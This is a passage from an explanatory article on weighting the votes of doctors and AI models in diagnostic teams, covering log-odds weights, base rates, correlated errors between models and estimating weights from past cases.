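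The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had proved it independently in 1979, and his paper with Grofman appeared in 1984. Shapley and Grofman learned after the proof that work in pattern recognition and automata theory dating back to 1961 already contained the mathematics. Machine-learning researchers still use the rule, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves it again for combining the outputs of several expert models.

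Shapley and Grofman label their logarithms as natural, but the printed values are to base 10. For example, they give a member with 90% accuracy a weight of 0.95, where the natural logarithm gives 2.20. The decisions are the same either way, because changing the base multiplies every weight by the same number.

### How many doctors can outvote the AI

Each doctor has a weight of ln 3, or 1.10. If all the doctors who vote oppose the AI, they outvote it when their combined weight is greater than the AI's:

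| AI's accuracy | AI's odds | AI's weight | Doctors needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 3 (two would tie) |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 3 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 | 7 |

A doctor who sides with the AI cancels out one who opposes it, so if one doctor supports the 95%-accurate AI, four others must oppose it to outvote it. The number of doctors needed grows slowly as the AI becomes more accurate, because its weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. Tripling those odds, which cuts the AI's error rate to roughly a third, adds one doctor to the number needed.

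A member's log-odds weight depends only on that member's own accuracy, so a hospital can calculate it once and use it on any panel. The weight's effect still depends on the other members, and can range from changing no decisions to determining all of them. In a team of two doctors and an AI, any AI weight between 0 and 2.20 leads to the same decisions as equal votes. The 85% AI's log-odds weight falls within this range, so the team still scores 88.1%. Once the AI's accuracy passes 90%, its vote determines every decision.

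The best rule can change abruptly even though the weights change smoothly. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three members have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, and the best rule lets the 70% member decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority. Choosing the wrong rule near such a switch reduces accuracy only slightly. With two doctors and an AI that is right in 91% of cases, a majority vote is right in 90.4%. This is reassuring because a hospital can only estimate its members' accuracy.

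A mathematical result also supports the advice from Choudhary and colleagues that members judge before seeing each other's answers. *The Significance of Independent Decisions* proves that, if the team uses the best weights, no pattern of members copying one another can improve on independent votes. When a doctor repeats the AI's answer, the team loses the information from her own reading. The proof assumes that each member's accuracy is fixed, so it doesn't cover discussions that improve members' judgement.

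The one exception is when an organisation insists on equal votes. If two doctors always copied the AI, which is 95% accurate, the majority's accuracy would rise from 91.9% to 95%. Their copying would compensate for a bad voting rule by letting the AI decide every case.

### Rare diseases and costly mistakes

Real cases seldom start at even odds, and a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, cover both complications by adding two constants to the vote total. Count each "cancer" vote as +1 and each "harmless" vote as −1, and multiply it by the member's weight. The team should then answer "cancer" if

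sum of weighted votes + ln(a/(1 − a)) + ln(B₁/B₂) > 0

Here, a is the share of moles that are cancerous, B₁ is the benefit of answering correctly rather than wrongly when a mole is cancerous, and B₂ is the corresponding benefit when it is harmless.

If 10% of moles are cancerous, the first constant is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. If both mistakes are equally bad, the second constant is 0, and the team answers "cancer" only if both doctors and the 85%-accurate AI vote for it. If catching a cancer is instead worth 20 times as much as sparing a healthy patient a biopsy, the second constant is ln 20 = 3.00, and the two constants add up to +0.80. The AI's vote for "cancer" is now enough even if both doctors disagree, but one doctor's vote is still not enough if the other doctor and the AI disagree.

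The constants can also make voting pointless. The weights of two doctors and the 85% AI add up to 3.93, so if fewer than 1 in 52 moles were cancerous and both mistakes were equally bad, the rule would give "harmless" even if all three voted "cancer". The arithmetic is correct, but few clinics would accept the result, because they don't regard the two mistakes as equally bad. The ratio of B₁ to B₂ is a value judgement, so it can't be worked out from records of the members' accuracy.

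### Different error rates for each answer

Nitzan and Paroush assume that each member is equally accurate on both kinds of case. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich use the example of doctors who diagnose sick patients more accurately than healthy ones. For such members, the second step of the derivation needs both the share s of cancerous moles that a member flags and the share t of harmless moles that the member clears. A "cancer" vote then has weight ln(s/(1 − t)), and a "harmless" vote has weight ln(t/(1 − s)).

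Suppose the AI's designers set it to miss few cancers, so that it flags 95% of cancerous moles but clears only 75% of harmless ones. If half the moles are cancerous, its overall accuracy is still 85%, but its votes now have different weights:

| AI's vote | Factor | Weight | Doctors needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancer" | 0.95/0.25 = 3.8 | 1.34 | 2 |
| "Harmless" | 0.75/0.05 = 15 | 2.71 | 3 |

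The AI often raises false alarms, so its "cancer" votes should get less weight than its "harmless" votes. If a team gave both kinds of vote a weight of 1.73, two doctors could overrule the AI when it votes "harmless", which is when it is most reliable.

Separate rates also help avoid counting the same fact twice. A doctor who knows that few moles are cancerous may already be reluctant to answer "cancer". She will then clear many harmless moles but miss more cancerous ones, and a single accuracy figure does not show this. If the team used that figure and also added the constant for rarity, it would answer "harmless" too often.

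The same formulas apply to members who do worse than chance. A member with 50% accuracy has a weight of 0, and one with 25% accuracy has a weight of −1.10. The negative weight counts that member's vote for the opposite answer, which makes it as useful as a doctor's. But such a low score is more likely to come from a fault, such as swapped labels in the software, and a team that reverses the votes will be reversing good ones once someone fixes the fault. Excluding the member is safer, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for AI models that perform worse than random guessing.

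### More than two options

Ai and colleagues derived the best weights for combining the answers of several language models to multiple-choice questions, and the mathematics is the same if some of the members are people. With K options, the weight is

ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p))

With two options, this is the log-odds weight. With more options, every member's weight increases, because members who make independent errors rarely choose the same wrong answer. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence than in a yes-or-no vote.

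When a team chooses among five possible diagnoses, a doctor's vote has a weight of ln 12 = 2.48, and the vote of an AI that is 95% accurate has a weight of ln 76 = 4.33. Two doctors who agree can therefore outvote the AI, which they couldn't do on a yes-or-no question, and the team is right 96.3% of the time. The two doctors can no longer outvote the AI once its accuracy exceeds 97.3%, compared with 90% when there are only two options.

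The formula assumes that a member who errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong answers. Ai and colleagues ensure this by randomly shuffling the option labels (A, B, C and so on). Shuffling doesn't help if a rare disease looks just like a common one. Both doctors will then tend to choose the common one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Members can also rank or score the options. In the Borda count, each member's first choice among N options earns N − 1 points, the second N − 2, and the last 0. Georgiou (2015), in *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms*, describes weighted versions for combining machine classifiers, in which designers choose how many points each rank earns. If only first place earns a point, the method becomes an ordinary vote.

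Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, use scores for both people and AI. Each member gives the most plausible diagnosis a 0 and less plausible ones higher numbers, and the diagnosis with the lowest total wins. In one of their examples, three members give these scores:

| Diagnosis | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
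| Cold | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

Cold wins, as it would in a simple vote. If member 1 had given flu a 7 instead of a 4, flu would have won by 7 to 6, although two of the three members consider a cold most likely. Scoring lets one confident member overrule two doubtful ones, which helps only if a 7 means the same level of confidence to everyone.

Karge and colleagues also model how much influence an AI can safely have on a panel. The people rank the diagnoses alone and then see the AI's first choice. Each person adopts it with probability π and otherwise keeps their own. Only the people vote. Let d be the margin by which the panel, before seeing the advice, favours the correct diagnosis over any wrong one. The model guarantees a minimum accuracy only if π is below d/(1 + d). If d is 0.3, for example, each person may copy the AI in at most 23% of cases.

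For 50 people, three diagnoses and a d of 0.3, their formula guarantees that the panel is right at least 79% of the time without AI advice. If each person copies the AI with 10% probability and the AI is right only 20% of the time, the guarantee drops to 16%. With a perfect AI it is 68%, which is still lower than without AI, even though copying correct answers can only help. Karge and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case assumptions behind the formula. Their model therefore sets out conditions under which a panel remains reliable despite AI influence, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether the advice would make its panel better or worse.

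### One doctor and one AI

Many hospitals would have only one doctor and one AI for each case. Fixed weights can't make such a team better than its better member, because the member with the larger weight decides every disagreement.

The team can do better if the weights vary from case to case. The derivation from Bayes' rule also holds if p is the probability that a member is right about a particular case, and a member's calibrated confidence gives that probability.

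Suppose the AI's 85% conceals two kinds of case. On 68% of cases it is 97% sure and right 97% of the time. On the other 32% it is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Its weight is 3.48 on the first kind and 0.41 on the second, while the doctor's is always 1.10. Her vote prevails whenever the AI is unsure, and the team's accuracy is

0.68 × 0.97 + 0.32 × 0.75 = 0.90

This calculation assumes that the doctor is right on 75% of the cases where the AI is unsure. Her errors on these cases don't have to be independent of the AI's, because the team follows her on all of them. If the cases are hard for her too and she is right on only 65%, the team scores 87%. At 60% the team does no better than the AI alone, and below that it does worse.

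The doctor's confidence can also help. Suppose she is 95% sure in half the cases and 55% sure in the other half, and is right at those rates. When the AI is unsure, the team should follow her if she is sure and the AI if she isn't, which raises the team's accuracy to about 91%.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) derives a similar rule from signal detection theory, which treats each judgement as a noisy measurement. In its model, weighting each judgement by confidence is the best way for a person and an AI to choose between their answers, and the pair can beat its better member only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold.

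Poor calibration can cancel the whole gain. If the AI reported 90% confidence on the cases where it is right 60% of the time, its weight there would be 2.20 instead of 0.41. It would then win every disagreement, and the team's accuracy would fall back to 85%. The log-odds formula is especially sensitive near certainty. An AI that reports 99.9% confidence gets a weight of 6.91 for that case, more than the combined weight of six doctors. A team should therefore base the weights on how often the AI has been right at each level of reported confidence, rather than on the reported figure.

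Larger teams also benefit from weights that follow the AI's confidence. In a team of two doctors and the AI, the AI then decides alone when its confidence is high, and the three members decide by majority when it is low. This team scores 91.2%, compared with 88.1% under fixed weights. The second doctor adds only about one percentage point to what one doctor and the AI achieve, because her vote matters only when the AI's confidence is low.

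### What human votes add as the AI improves

The following table shows the best accuracy that a team can reach with fixed weights on yes-or-no questions if all members err independently:

| AI alone | AI and 2 doctors | AI and 3 doctors | AI and 5 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% |

Five doctors remove more than half of the errors made by an AI that is 85% accurate, about a third of those made by a 95% accurate AI, and a seventh of those made by a 99% accurate AI. In the last case, five people would have to read every scan to prevent about 14 errors in 10,000 scans.

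Even that small gain depends heavily on the doctors erring independently. They can overrule the 99%-accurate AI only if all five oppose it. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together in about 0.1% of cases. If misleading images caused all five to be wrong in more than about 0.24% of cases, letting them overrule the AI would do more harm than good.

Human votes help more when the team uses them selectively. Suppose the 95% AI is sure about 90% of cases and right on 99% of those, but right on only 59% of the rest. One doctor who decides only the unsure cases would bring the team to 96.6%. Five doctors who vote on every case with fixed weights would bring it to 96.7%, but they would need 50 times as many readings. When the AI is highly accurate, a doctor's vote therefore adds little on most cases, but it can add a lot on the few where the AI is unsure, as long as she really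 is right on 75% of them.

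## When members make the same mistakes

Suppose a hospital has a team of two doctors and the AI that is 85% accurate, and adds a second copy of the same AI. The copies always give the same answer, so the fourth vote adds no information. The log-odds rule still gives each copy a weight of 1.73. Their combined weight is 3.47, against 2.20 for the two doctors, so the copies decide every case and the team's accuracy falls from 88.1% to 85%.

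The rule fails here because it multiplies the odds by a factor for each vote, which assumes that members err independently. If both doctors vote "cancer" and both copies vote "harmless", the rule divides the doctors' odds of 9 by 5.67 twice, giving odds of 0.28, or a 22% probability of cancer. But the second copy always votes the same way as the first, so the odds should be divided only once, and the true probability is still 61%. The rule also overstates the team's accuracy. If the two AI systems erred independently, the four members would be right in 91.4% of cases, with ties settled by a coin toss.

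Exact copies of a model are easy to handle because the team can give them a single shared vote, but different models that share only some of their errors are harder.

### Partly shared errors

To measure the error correlation r between two members, write down 1 for each case a member gets wrong and 0 for each case it gets right, and calculate the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two lists. It is 0 if the members err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. If both have accuracy p, then

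chance that both are wrong = (1 − p)² + r·p(1 − p)

The chance that both are right increases by the same amount, r·p(1 − p). For two models that are each 85% accurate, this gives:

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Odds that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3% | 2.3% | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 75.4% | 5.4% | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 78.6% | 8.6% | 9.1 |
| 0.75 | 81.8% | 11.8% | 6.9 |
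| 1 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 5.7 |

If two doctors make independent errors, the odds that they are right when they agree are 9 to 1. They should therefore outvote two agreeing models once the models' error correlation exceeds about 0.51, even though each model is more accurate than either doctor.

Doctors also share errors, and this weakens the main result for the round table. If r is the error correlation between the two doctors, and the AI errs independently of both, the majority of the three is right with probability

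0.881 − 0.131r

At a correlation of 0.24, the majority is only as accurate as the AI alone.

Correlations between pairs of members don't fully determine how accurately a larger group votes, because they don't show how often three or more members are wrong together. If three doctors are each right 75% of the time and no two of them are correlated, their majority vote could be right anywhere from 81% to 94% of the time. If they were fully independent, it would be right 84% of the time.

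### Weights for numerical estimates

For estimates such as the size of a tumour, there is an exact formula for the best weights when errors are correlated. It assumes that no member is systematically too high or too low. The weights are

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones and Σ is the error covariance matrix, a square table with each member's error variance on the diagonal and each pair's error covariance in the other cells. The covariance of two members' errors is the correlation between those errors times their standard deviations. Multiplying the inverse of Σ by the column of ones gives the relative weights, and the division makes them add up to 1. Of all weights that add up to 1, these give the combined estimate the smallest error variance.

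For one person and one AI, the AI's weight is

(person's variance − covariance) / (person's variance + AI's variance − 2 × covariance)

Suppose the person's error variance is 4 and the AI's is 1:

| Error correlation | AI's weight | Person's weight | Error variance of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the person's estimate adds nothing to the AI's. Above that, the person's weight is negative, and the combined estimate lies outside the range between the two individual estimates. For example, if the AI measures 30 mm and the doctor measures 31.5 mm, a correlation of 0.8 gives a combined estimate of 1.33 × 30 − 0.33 × 31.5 = 29.5 mm.

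When the AI's estimate is too high, the doctor's is too high by 1.6 times as much on average. The team can therefore use her estimate to correct the AI's. If hers is higher, both are probably too high, and the team should choose a figure below both.

In practice, a negative weight is risky because the team has to know the correlation accurately. If the correlation is 0.8, the weights chosen for it reduce the error variance from 1.00, for the AI alone, to 0.80. If the true correlation is 0.5, the same weights raise the variance to 1.33, and if it is 0.2, they raise it to 1.87. A doctor who knew the rule could also lower the team's estimate by raising her own. Setting negative weights to zero, which here means following the AI, avoids these problems but gives up the possible reduction to 0.80.

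Similar weights have proved unreliable in votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the inverse correlation matrix to weight the votes of nine language models on four tasks. Compared with a simple majority, the weights raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points on three tasks but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on the fourth. Kohli suspects that the weights fitted chance patterns in the correlations.

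### How many independent members a team really has

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The number is easy to calculate if all n members are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation r. Averaging n such estimates gives an error variance of

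σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

where σ² is the variance of one member. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of members. Kohli credits the same formula to Leslie Kish, who used it for survey samples.

| Members | Effective number at r = 0.3 | Effective number at r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
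| 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 1.3 |

As a team grows, its effective number approaches 1/r. Four models with a correlation of 0.75 count as about 1.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1.33.

The same arithmetic explains why Condorcet's theorem fails for such groups. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of members who vote correctly. With 100 independent members of 85% accuracy, that share has a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points and practically never drops below half. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation is 31 points, so the majority is often wrong, and adding members barely reduces the standard deviation.

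*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) turns this into a limit on accuracy. In its model, every answer depends on a hidden score that is partly common to all members and partly individual. If α is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate of an unlimited number of members is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

For α = 0.85 and ρ = 0.75, this is 11.6%. Even infinitely many models that are each 85% accurate would then be right only 88.4% of the time, about the same as one such model and two doctors who err independently. The hidden correlation ρ is higher than the error correlation r it produces, so models whose errors correlate at r = 0.75 would do worse.

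### What studies of AI models have measured

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven developers. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them.

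Other studies since 2025 have found stronger correlations:

- Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models determine the outcomes of 1,189 prediction-market questions, such as whether a company had gone public.
- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three companies' models to forecast 568 events.
- *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared three models' trading calls on shares.
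- Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested four models on real and AI-generated photographs of the kind people submit in legal disputes.

| Study | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 on average | 2.2 |
| Kota | 3 | 0.53–0.69 | 1.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | 4 | 0.66–0.84 | 1.2 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 on average | 1.2 |
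| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The figures are not fully comparable. Kota gave all three models the same search results, so a misleading article could mislead all of them. Spiro defined a forecast's error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two perfect forecasters who both give a coin toss 50% would therefore have identical errors, so part of the 0.77 reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Still, all five studies used models from several developers, and no panel was worth more than 2.2 independent members.

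Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44 and pairs from different developers 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If a hospital replaces both of its models with more accurate ones, the second may therefore add less than before.

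Kim and colleagues also found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Anyone who gave them separate votes because they had different names would have made the same mistake as the hospital with two copies of one AI.

Shared wrong answers also weaken the case for giving votes extra weight when there are more than two options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

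Weights based only on accuracy recover little of this loss. In Kohli's main test, they raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. In Kota's test, weighting votes by confidence gave 83.4%, one percentage point more than the best model. Both methods can reduce the influence of a weak model, but they still count an error several times when several good models make it.

### How people's errors differ from AI errors

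Tan and colleagues showed 136 people without forensic training the same kind of photographs as the four models. The models' errors correlated with one another at 0.66–0.84 but with people's at only 0.26–0.34. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, whereas four independent detectors with the same average accuracy would all have missed 9.9%. People were right and most of the models were wrong on 18.8% of all images. The reverse was true on 10.4%, and both groups were wrong on 15.2%.

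The models never called a real photograph fake, so all their errors were missed fakes. Much of the overlap in their errors may come from a shared bias towards calling images real rather than a shared inability to tell real from fake. People made both kinds of error at similar rates. They also used everyday knowledge. One participant recognised a fake because nobody would serve burnt toast with fresh tomatoes, while all four models labelled the image real with high confidence.

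Earlier work found the same pattern with image-recognition networks. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five networks name the objects in 4,800 distorted pictures. Their model gives each person or network a hidden score for every possible label and allows these scores to be correlated between members. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65–0.75 between two networks.

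Their definition of complementarity is different from the usual one. A mixed pair has to beat a pair of people and a pair of networks, rather than its own better member. To derive the condition for this, let d be a member's skill, meaning how far the score for the correct label lies above the scores for wrong ones, in standard deviations. Two equally skilled members whose scores correlate at ρ have a joint skill of

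d√(2/(1 + ρ))

The expression under the root is the effective number of members for a pair. A person of skill h and a network of skill m have a joint skill of

√((h² + m² − 2ρhm)/(1 − ρ²))

The mixed pair is complementary if its joint skill is higher than that of two people and that of two networks. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate this with correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. With these values, different errors can make up for one member's lower skill, but only to a limited extent. The person needs at least 72% of the network's skill, or two networks would do better. The network needs at least 79% of the person's skill, or two people would do better.

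The networks in that experiment were much less capable than current AI, so its estimates are mainly of historical interest, but the condition still applies.

### Mixed crowds

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) tested whether these differences improve decisions. People and 18 language models judged whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping groups such as men and women. The average person was right on 55% of the headlines and the average model on about 61%.

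Abels and Lenaerts measured the overlap between two members with the Q-statistic. Let N₁₁ be the number of cases both get right, N₀₀ the number both get wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers that only one of them gets right. Then

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

For the doctor and the AI whose errors are independent, Q is (510 × 30 − 90 × 170) / (510 × 30 + 90 × 170), which is 0. Q averaged 0.855 among models, 0.387 among people and 0.548 in mixed groups. Q is usually larger than the error correlation for the same data. At these accuracies, the three averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.55, 0.2 and 0.3.

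The accuracy of groups of eight depended on both the members and the weights:

| Group | Equal weights | One weight per member | Weights that vary by headline topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Models with the best benchmark scores | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and the best-scoring models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

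The mixed group did best in every column, but with equal weights it was less accurate than the best single model, GPT-4o, which scored 72.1%. It beat GPT-4o only when the weights reflected how members had performed on other headlines. With weights that varied by topic, eight people also beat eight randomly chosen models, although the average person was less accurate than the average model. Different people were good at different topics, which the weights could reflect, whereas the models tended to get the same headlines wrong.

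These results come from a single set of headlines, which the researchers chose because they provoke social biases. People may disagree more on such headlines than doctors do on scans, so the gain for mixed groups may be smaller in medicine.

### Choosing a member who is different

Suppose a hospital has an AI that measures tumours with an error variance of 1. It can add a second AI with an error variance of 1.2, whose errors correlate with the first AI's at 0.9, or a doctor with an error variance of 4, whose errors are independent of both. With the best weights, the results are:

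| Team | Error variance |
|---|---|
| First AI alone | 1.00 |
| First AI and second AI | 0.999 |
| First AI and doctor | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.799 |

In the team of three, the first AI has a weight of 0.75, the doctor 0.20 and the second AI 0.05. The doctor should get four times as much weight as the second AI, even though her error variance is more than three times as large. If the team weighted each member only by that member's own error variance, the second AI would get more than three times the doctor's weight.

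In a majority vote, too, a less accurate member can help more than a more accurate one if its errors are independent. For example, two models might each be 85% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.75. By the formula for correlated voters in *Unanimously Bullish*, adding a third model like them makes the majority right 85.3% of the time. Adding a doctor who is 75% accurate and errs independently makes it right 86.6% of the time. Even if the doctor were only 55% accurate, the majority would do as well as with the third model.

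This calculation favours the doctor, because she only affects the outcome when the two models disagree, and those cases may be hard for her too. If she is right on fewer than 55% of them, the third model is the better choice, however well she does on the rest. A hospital choosing between candidates should therefore compare their accuracy on cases where its current members disagree, as well as their overall accuracy.

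A person's errors stay different from the AI's only if she judges before consulting it. Spiro looked for signs of AI influence on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards what AI models would have predicted, but Spiro found no significant influence after accounting for forecasts becoming more accurate over time. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. It is therefore weak evidence that votes stay independent in workplaces where less experienced people consult an AI before voting.

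## Estimating the weights from past decisions

A team never knows its members' exact accuracies. It has to estimate them from past cases, and a short record can be misleading. Suppose a hospital has scored an AI on 50 cases and found it right in 85% of them, which gives a log-odds weight of 1.73. If n is the number of scored cases and p the measured accuracy, the standard error of the weight is about

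1/√(n·p(1 − p))

Here it is 0.40, and the 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.96 to 2.51. Longer records narrow the range slowly:

| Scored cases | 95% range of the weight | Corresponding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 to 2.96 | 62% to 95% |
| 50 | 0.96 to 2.51 | 72% to 92% |
| 140 | 1.27 to 2.20 | 78% to 90% |
| 500 | 1.49 to 1.98 | 82% to 88% |

The AI should overrule two doctors who are each 75% accurate only if its weight exceeds 2.20, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. Fifty cases are too few to tell whether it does. About 140 cases are enough to rule out 90% if the AI's measured accuracy is again 85%. But an AI whose true accuracy is 85% will score higher than that about half the time, so the hospital needs about 300 cases for an 80% chance of ruling out 90%. The threshold of 2.20 is also an estimate, because it depends on the doctors' accuracies. If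 the hospital has to measure those too, the 140 cases increase to about 330 for each member.

### Equal or estimated weights

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas giving every predictor the same weight often predict new cases about as well as formulas with fitted weights. Forecasting researchers have also found that a simple average of several forecasts often beats an average with weights estimated from past errors. Estimated weights reflect both real differences between members and the luck in their records, while equal weights ignore both.

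For numerical estimates, it is possible to calculate which matters more. Suppose an AI's error variance is 1, a doctor's is larger, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The table shows how much each method adds to the error variance of the best possible average:

| Doctor's error variance | AI's best weight | Added by equal weights | Added by weights estimated from 20 cases | Cases needed for estimated weights to win |
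|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.027 | about 120 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 0.030 | about 7 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.450 | 0.026 | 2 |

If the members are almost equally good, equal weights are close to the best possible, so a team needs a long record of past decisions to improve on them. A short record is enough if one member is much better.

In a vote, an estimation error matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose the hospital lets the AI overrule the two doctors if the AI gets more than 45 of 50 test cases right, and otherwise gives all three equal votes. If the AI's true accuracy is 85%, it will pass by luck 11% of the time, and the team's accuracy will then be 85% instead of 88.1%. On average, using the test lowers the team's accuracy by about 0.35 percentage points compared with always using equal votes. If the AI's true accuracy is 95%, it will pass 90% of the time, and the test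 will raise the team's accuracy by about 2.8 points on average. A hospital that is unsure which of the two accuracies is the true one should therefore use the test unless it is at least 89% sure that it is 85%.

The nine language models in Kohli's panel were too similar for weights to help much. On the main task, their accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so the largest log-odds weight was only about 1.6 times the smallest. On the other three tasks, weighting votes by accuracy did no better than counting them equally, even though Kohli calculated the weights from known answers.

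### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A team can also choose weights between the equal and the estimated ones. One way is to add imaginary cases to each member's record, all with the group's average accuracy. The two doctors and the AI average 78.3%, so 50 imaginary cases would include about 39 right answers. After 50 real cases for each member, the estimates change as follows:

| Member | Measured accuracy | Weight | Accuracy after shrinking | Weight after shrinking |
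|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doctor | 75% | 1.10 | 76.7% | 1.19 |
| AI | 85% | 1.73 | 81.7% | 1.49 |

As the real record grows, the imaginary cases matter less. After 500 real cases, the AI's weight would be 1.69. Shrinking also keeps weights finite. If an AI gets all of its first 20 cases right, its log-odds weight is infinite without the 50 imaginary cases and 1.70 with them.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, suggest Beta distributions for unknown accuracies, which amount to adding imaginary right and wrong answers. The right number of imaginary cases depends on how much members really differ. If μ is the average accuracy of comparable members and v is the variance of their true accuracies, the number is

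μ(1 − μ)/v − 1

If doctors average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this gives 63 imaginary cases, or 15 if the standard deviation is 10 points. A hospital that has results for similar AI systems should shrink its AI's estimated accuracy towards their average, because the doctors' average is weak evidence of how accurate an AI is likely to be.

### Learning from cases with known answers

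If the correct answers are available, a team can set its weights in five steps:

1. Collect cases whose answers come from an independent source, such as a biopsy. If the "correct" answer is one doctor's opinion, members who share her mistakes will look more accurate than they are.
2. Have every member judge every case without seeing the others' answers.
3. Count each member's right answers. If a member's error rates differ for cancerous and harmless moles, count the two groups separately. This requires more cases: if 10% of moles are cancerous, 500 cases include only 50 cancers.
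4. Shrink the accuracies and convert them into weights.
5. Test the weighted vote on cases that played no part in setting the weights, and compare it with equal votes and with the best member alone.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 2,133 written medical cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave five ranked diagnoses per case. Software then matched different wordings of the same disease to one entry in a standard medical vocabulary.

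A diagnosis in place r on a member's list earned 1/r points, multiplied by the member's weight. The group's first choice was the diagnosis with the most points. Zöller and colleagues set the weights on one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 50 different splits. Every weight started at 1 and changed after each training case:

new weight = old weight + member's score × (1 − average score of the group)

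When only the first diagnosis counts, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A member then gains more for being right when others are wrong, and gains nothing when everyone is right.

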